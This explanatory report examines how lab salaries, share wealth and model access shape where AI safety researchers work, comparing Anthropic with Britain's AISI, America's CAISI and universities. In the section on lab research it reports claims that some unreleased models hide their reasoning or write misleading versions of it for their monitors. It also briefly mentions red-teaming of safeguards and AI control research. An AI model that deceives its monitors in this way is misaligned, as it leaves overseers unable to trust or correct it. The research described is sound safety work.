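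That could be why the sources in Mills' November article were anonymous. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said employees increasingly doubted that the strongest unreleased models could ever be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

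The article appeared five days after Anthropic's listing, when insiders still couldn't sell most of their shares, so some of the doubters may be staying for the money. Others may stay because they think they can do more good there. Anyone discussing confidential models would want anonymity, whether or not they owned shares.

### Enough money to leave

Once shares vest, they can have the opposite effect, because a researcher with several million dollars can live without a salary while criticising a former employer. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for their employers for years, so their shares had presumably vested. Robinson had been at OpenAI for three and a half years. The timing fits the idea that money frees people to speak, but people who have stayed longer have also seen more to criticise.

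Anthropic's listing should strengthen this effect, because the company will have no say in whether former employees can sell their shares once the lock-up ends. A researcher who intends to speak out may still prefer to sell first. Employees' holdings at the listing are estimated to average $44 million, and a 5 per cent fall in the share price would cost someone with that amount $2.2 million. One person's criticism will rarely move the price that much, but someone about to reveal a serious failure could not rule that out.

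### Is a lab the best place to do safety research?

Researchers inside a lab can study models that outsiders can't access. According to Mills, the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI are far more powerful than the public ones, and some conceal their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. An outsider with only the public models might not discover such behaviour until much later. Insiders can also change how a lab trains a model, or argue for delaying it. If every worried researcher resigned, the companies would presumably keep building the same models with less careful staff.

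This is close to Anthropic's justification for existing. According to Coxon, the company's staff believe that no rival will act as responsibly as they will, and that they therefore have the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. But other labs can reason the same way. Marks wrote that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors, and if each of them speeds up for that reason, all of them have less time for safety research.

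Critics also argue that safety researchers help a lab grow by making it more respectable and its products easier to sell. For example, training models on people's judgements of their answers began largely as alignment research and then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Insiders may also have less influence than they hope. Robinson oversaw a dozen safety reports and still concluded that OpenAI was not taking enough care, though we can't know how much worse those launches would have been without him.

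Researchers can also have influence by leaving. Coxon's post got more than 115 million views within days. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged afterward, helped by the labs' chief executives calling for a slowdown. But people listened partly because Coxon had just come from Anthropic, and because Hubinger and Marks, who still worked there, backed up some of what he said. A researcher who had never worked at a lab could hardly have had the same effect.

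Whether a safety researcher adds more at a lab or at an outside organisation depends largely on who would otherwise do the job. Suppose a researcher would produce ten useful safety results a year at a lab, and the next-best candidate would produce eight. By taking the job, the researcher adds only two. At an outside organisation with weaker models, the same person might produce four results, all of which are a gain if the post would otherwise stay empty. But if the lab's next-best candidate would produce only five, the researcher would add five by joining the lab, which makes it the better choice.

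When a lab raises its salaries, it attracts better applicants, so the next-best candidate is nearly as good as the first and each person's choice to work there matters less. An outside employer that pays a fraction as much may have no second candidate, so a person's choice to work there may matter more.

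## Can governments, nonprofits and universities still staff safety research?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, has more than 100 technical staff in London, where Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI also have offices. Its highest standard technical salary is £145,000, which is 39 per cent of the top salary Anthropic advertises for alignment research in London. A public body can therefore still recruit safety researchers on much lower pay. It is less clear whether it can keep its most senior people, or whether universities can compete at all.

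### Government pay beside lab pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its whole technical pay scale. Salaries start at £65,000 for the most junior researchers and rise through five levels to £145,000, according to a *Misuse Red Team* job advertisement that closed in September 2026. The team looks for ways around the safeguards meant to stop criminals and others from misusing AI models.

The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In December 2025, NIST advertised a CAISI post in Washington or San Francisco at $120,579 to $195,200 (NIST, 2025). By February, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) listed a slightly higher range, with a maximum of $197,200. That is also the general legal ceiling on federal salaries, so CAISI can't offer more without special authority.

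The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, pays much less than either. Its *AI Security Research Engineer* (2026) offered a salary of £45,505 to £51,241 in April. Anthropic's pay bands for alignment research in spring 2026 were £260,000 to £370,000 in London and $350,000 to $500,000 in San Francisco. The next table compares these bands with pay at all three employers.

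| Employer and city | Salary range | Minimum, as a share of Anthropic's | Maximum, as a share of Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, London | £65,000–£145,000 | 25% | 39% |
| CAISI, San Francisco | $121,785–$197,200 | 35% | 39% |
| Alan Turing Institute, London | £45,505–£51,241 | 18% | 14% |

Comparing minimum salaries is less useful, because Anthropic might not hire someone who has only just qualified for AISI's lowest level. The top salaries at AISI and CAISI are the same share of the lab maximum, partly because Anthropic pays the same in London and San Francisco. If Anthropic's London salaries were a third lower, AISI's best-paid researchers would earn 59 per cent of the lab maximum. Equal lab pay has removed an advantage that a public employer in London would otherwise have had over one in San Francisco.

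Tax narrows the London gap only slightly. Someone on £145,000 takes home about £89,000 a year before pension contributions, compared with £208,000 for someone on £370,000. AISI also pays about £21,600 a year into the pension of a researcher at its highest level, but Anthropic's staff receive shares, which can be worth more than their salaries.

AISI's total salaries for its top three levels are the same on its September 2026 scale as in JobLeads' *Research Engineer*, an April 2025 copy of an AISI advertisement. Between those dates, AISI raised the base salary at each of these levels by about £5,800 and cut a separate technical allowance by the same amount. Employer pension contributions depend only on base salary, so the change added about £1,700 a year to the contributions for each researcher at these levels.

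In early 2026 Anthropic raised the top of its London pay band for alignment research far more than the bottom. Within a few months, AISI's highest salary went from 54 to 39 per cent of Anthropic's maximum, although the wider band may include more senior posts. The gap has probably widened most for the experienced people whom AISI would find hardest to replace.

### Vacancies and departures

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) listed four specific vacancies and four general invitations to express interest, including one for research directors. Four vacancies is few for an organisation of about 200 people, but one advertisement can lead to several appointments, and an employer with a fixed budget may not advertise every post it would like to fill. If a fifth of the technical staff left each year, AISI would need about 20 recruits a year to replace them.

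The labs' expansion could make those recruits harder to find. If Anthropic fills its new London offices and its proportion of safety researchers stays the same, it will have about 240 safety researchers, 180 more than in April. That increase would be well above the total number of technical staff at AISI, where many of the most likely candidates already work.

CAISI seems to have more trouble hiring. NIST cited a "severe shortage of candidates" as its reason for recruiting for the Frontier Assessment post under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip parts of the normal federal hiring process. But an agency usually has to cite a shortage or a critical need to use this authority, so the phrase is weaker evidence than it sounds. CAISI also had 17 tasks to carry out under the White House's AI Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action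 Plan Priorities*.

AISI has had a lot of turnover among its leaders:

- Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott and became interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.
- In June 2026 AISI was advertising for both of its joint leaders, in the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* and the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*.
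- By November its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).
- The careers page, the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director.

Pay doesn't obviously explain these changes. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gives family reasons for returning to the San Francisco Bay Area, and is starting a nonprofit for alignment research there instead of joining a lab. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology adviser, became its vice-chair in September and began advising the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Junior researchers' moves to labs aren't announced like this, so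 AISI could be losing many more people to higher pay than this list suggests.

People also move from the labs to government. Irving left DeepMind for AISI, whose technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. They probably took large pay cuts, but someone with several million dollars of vested shares can afford to work for £145,000 more easily than a new graduate with student debt. High lab pay may therefore help AISI recruit a few people late in their careers while making it harder to recruit younger ones.

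### A small field

The supply of safety researchers is small. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety worldwide, up from about 300 in 2022, and that another 500 worked on policy and other non-technical areas. McAleese listed organisations that work on AI safety, estimated the number of relevant staff at each and added up the figures.

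A count made this way can miss a professor who studies how to make models reliable but doesn't call it AI safety. It also depends on guesses about the size of the labs' safety teams, which the labs don't publish. The true number in 2025 could easily have been several hundred higher, and it has probably grown since. Even so, an institute with 100 technical staff is a large employer in this field, and a few dozen researchers changing jobs can change which organizations do most of the research.

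Training programmes increase the supply of safety researchers. MATS, one of the best known, pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers for several months. Such programmes help the whole field, but labs hire from them too, so the number of graduates who stay in the field is a poor measure of whether other employers can hire them. If 80 of a programme's 100 graduates go into safety research and 50 of those join labs, public bodies, nonprofits and universities together gain only 30 people.

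### Universities and their students

Universities have the widest pay gap to close. Anthropic's lowest London salary for alignment research is five times the top salary the Alan Turing Institute offered an AI security engineer. The gap is not much smaller for the institute's more senior jobs. In June it offered £70,179 to £85,000 for a two-year post leading a team, and in November it offered a senior research associate £57,000 to £59,000. In the United States, a postdoc on about $50,000 could earn seven times as much at the bottom of Anthropic's pay band for alignment research.

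The Turing Institute also competes with AISI for staff. An engineer at the top of the institute's April pay range would gain almost £14,000 by taking AISI's lowest technical salary. The pay scale that helps AISI compete with the labs could therefore draw people away from other public research.

Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, documented a large movement of AI professors from North American universities to companies between 2004 and 2018. Students at the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. The study didn't look at safety research, but such departures could hurt it too, since a professor who leaves for a lab stops training doctoral students whom AISI might have hired five years later.

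Academics may care less about pay than researchers in companies do. The university scientists in Moretti and Wilson's study did not move for lower taxes. But those tax differences were worth only a few per cent of income, and a professor might still move for a 400 per cent raise.

### Special pay and faster hiring

AISI addresses the pay gap with a technical allowance, which at the highest level adds £70,395 to a base salary of £74,605, nearly doubling it. This measure has the best hiring results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government despite its lower salaries. CAISI, which has no such allowance, is struggling. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the allowance, because AISI also has better model access than most public bodies and has had strong political support.

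The main obstacle to paying more is probably defending the higher salaries to other civil servants, whose own pay would look even lower, rather than finding the money. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI's testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Giving 100 researchers an extra £100,000 each would cost about £11.5 million a year, including the employer's National Insurance, so £120 million would cover the raises for more than ten years.

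AISI has also tried to hire faster. The labs usually take a week from application to start date, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Ordinary civil service rules require open competition for each post, which takes much longer. In 2024 the commission, which regulates civil service hiring, began letting AISI recruit a small number of specialists without open competition if each job and hiring process met agreed conditions. The commission later raised the number and extended the approach to other organisations.

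The commission's decision to expand the scheme suggests that AISI was using it and following the rules. It is weaker evidence that the scheme attracted people who would otherwise have gone to a lab. Candidates may still go through six stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders, which would be hard to complete in a week. These exceptions are also meant to provide skills for a fixed period, so some turnover is expected.

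Security checks can slow hiring further. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas. But according to the red-team advertisement, it strongly prefers candidates eligible for a counter-terrorism check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain. A researcher at DeepMind in London would normally meet that condition, but an equally good one in California or Zurich often would not. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces EU rules for the most capable models, has even fewer candidates to choose from because it normally hires only EU citizens.

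CAISI also uses guest researchers and works with nonprofits, and AISI takes people on secondment, meaning they work there temporarily while still employed elsewhere. Another organisation can then pay a salary that the government can't. This works well for university researchers, but someone on secondment from a lab might be testing models made by the company they expect to return to.

### Grants and donations

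Governments can also pay for safety research without hiring the researchers. AISI's Alignment Project has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams around the world, an average of roughly £450,000 a team. Ignoring all other costs, that would cover Anthropic's minimum London salary for one person for less than two years, or a Turing research engineer's salary for about nine. The money funds much more work when it supports people who have already accepted university pay.

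The number of teams doesn't measure hiring, though. Some grants may bring new people into safety research, while others speed up work that would have happened anyway. It would be more useful to know how many of the researchers were new to alignment and how many keep working on it after the grant ends. Managing grants also takes time from the few technical staff who can judge the proposals. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching those staff and say that AISI shouldn't become a research funder.

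Donations could soon be larger than these grants. If Anthropic's employees gave away 0.1% of the estimated $232 billion of shares they held at its listing, nonprofits would receive $232 million, more than six times what the Alignment Project has awarded. At $1 million each, including computing, that would support 232 researchers for a year.

Nonprofits such as METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, are free to use donations to pay more than government pay scales allow. But most of the shares are locked up until 2027, so it is too early to tell from their hiring what this money will do. The donations could also create a conflict of interest, because publishing a serious flaw in one of Anthropic's models could reduce the donors' wealth. Donors with no stake in a lab wouldn't have this conflict, but they may not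 be as rich or as interested in AI safety.

### Access to models

AISI's researchers can study frontier models before release, which most other outside employers can't offer. For someone who mainly wants to test the most capable systems, that may be worth a large pay cut. But AISI has no legal power to demand access. In September 2026 the White House asked labs to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

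A short interruption probably did not make anyone resign, but it weakened one of AISI's best recruiting arguments. A researcher choosing between AISI and Anthropic now has to consider that another government could stop AISI's work by cutting off its access, while Anthropic's own staff would keep theirs.

OpenAI and Anthropic are to give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, and the government is spending £100 million on it. The credits can make jobs there more attractive by letting researchers run experiments that a university couldn't afford. But the lab can't pay salaries with them, and it would have to find a replacement if the companies didn't renew them.

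Anyone can download open-weight models, so researchers can study them without a company's permission. The AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A university with enough computing power can therefore do realistic safety research on fairly recent systems, though it still can't examine the labs' strongest unreleased models.

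### Is a move to a lab a loss?

An alignment researcher who leaves AISI for Anthropic may continue working on the same problem with more computing power and better models, which could benefit alignment research as a whole. The move is more of a loss if the person tested safeguards for the government, because AISI's red team shares its findings with Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, British officials and other governments. At Anthropic, the same person would mostly help one company and could not test its rivals' unreleased models.

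Irving once thought that most of the safety research worth doing belonged inside AI companies, and now calls that view "a bad take". Some work needs a lab, such as experiments with full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the newest models' internals. But Irving argues that lab researchers tend to concentrate on what is easiest to do there, and that shared culture and groupthink narrow their choices further. If those few approaches fail, the world will need people who have been trying others.

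Irving, who left to start an independent organisation, has an interest in this conclusion, but also worked at DeepMind and knows the case for the labs. AISI's work on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it, offers some support for the conclusion. When AISI began this research, no developer had such defences, so its researchers simulated them and then tried to break them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced systems that check their models' actions for signs of trouble, though AISI's work may not be the reason.

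Even researchers who stay outside the labs may become less independent if they hope to join one later. Someone at the top of AISI's scale could gain up to £225,000 a year in salary by moving to Anthropic's alignment team, and might hesitate to embarrass a future employer. The hope of being hired can also encourage scrutiny, since finding a serious flaw in a company's safeguards is a good way to demonstrate skill to that company. The incentive to go easy on a company is probably strongest in decisions that outsiders can't see, such as how hard to press for more access or whether to describe a risk as serious.

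Recruits from the labs know where a model's weaknesses are likely to be, but may still own shares in the company that made it. AISI could keep them away from tests of their former employer's models, but would then lose much of the benefit of hiring them. It could instead require them to sell their shares, but that would be a lot to ask of someone who expects the price to rise and is already taking a large pay cut.

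If Parliament passed a law giving AISI the right to test models, AISI would depend less on the goodwill of the companies and of Washington. Its researchers could then criticise a lab without worrying about losing access to its next model. But the right would be of little use without enough skilled people to run the tests, and AISI would probably need more of them than it has now.
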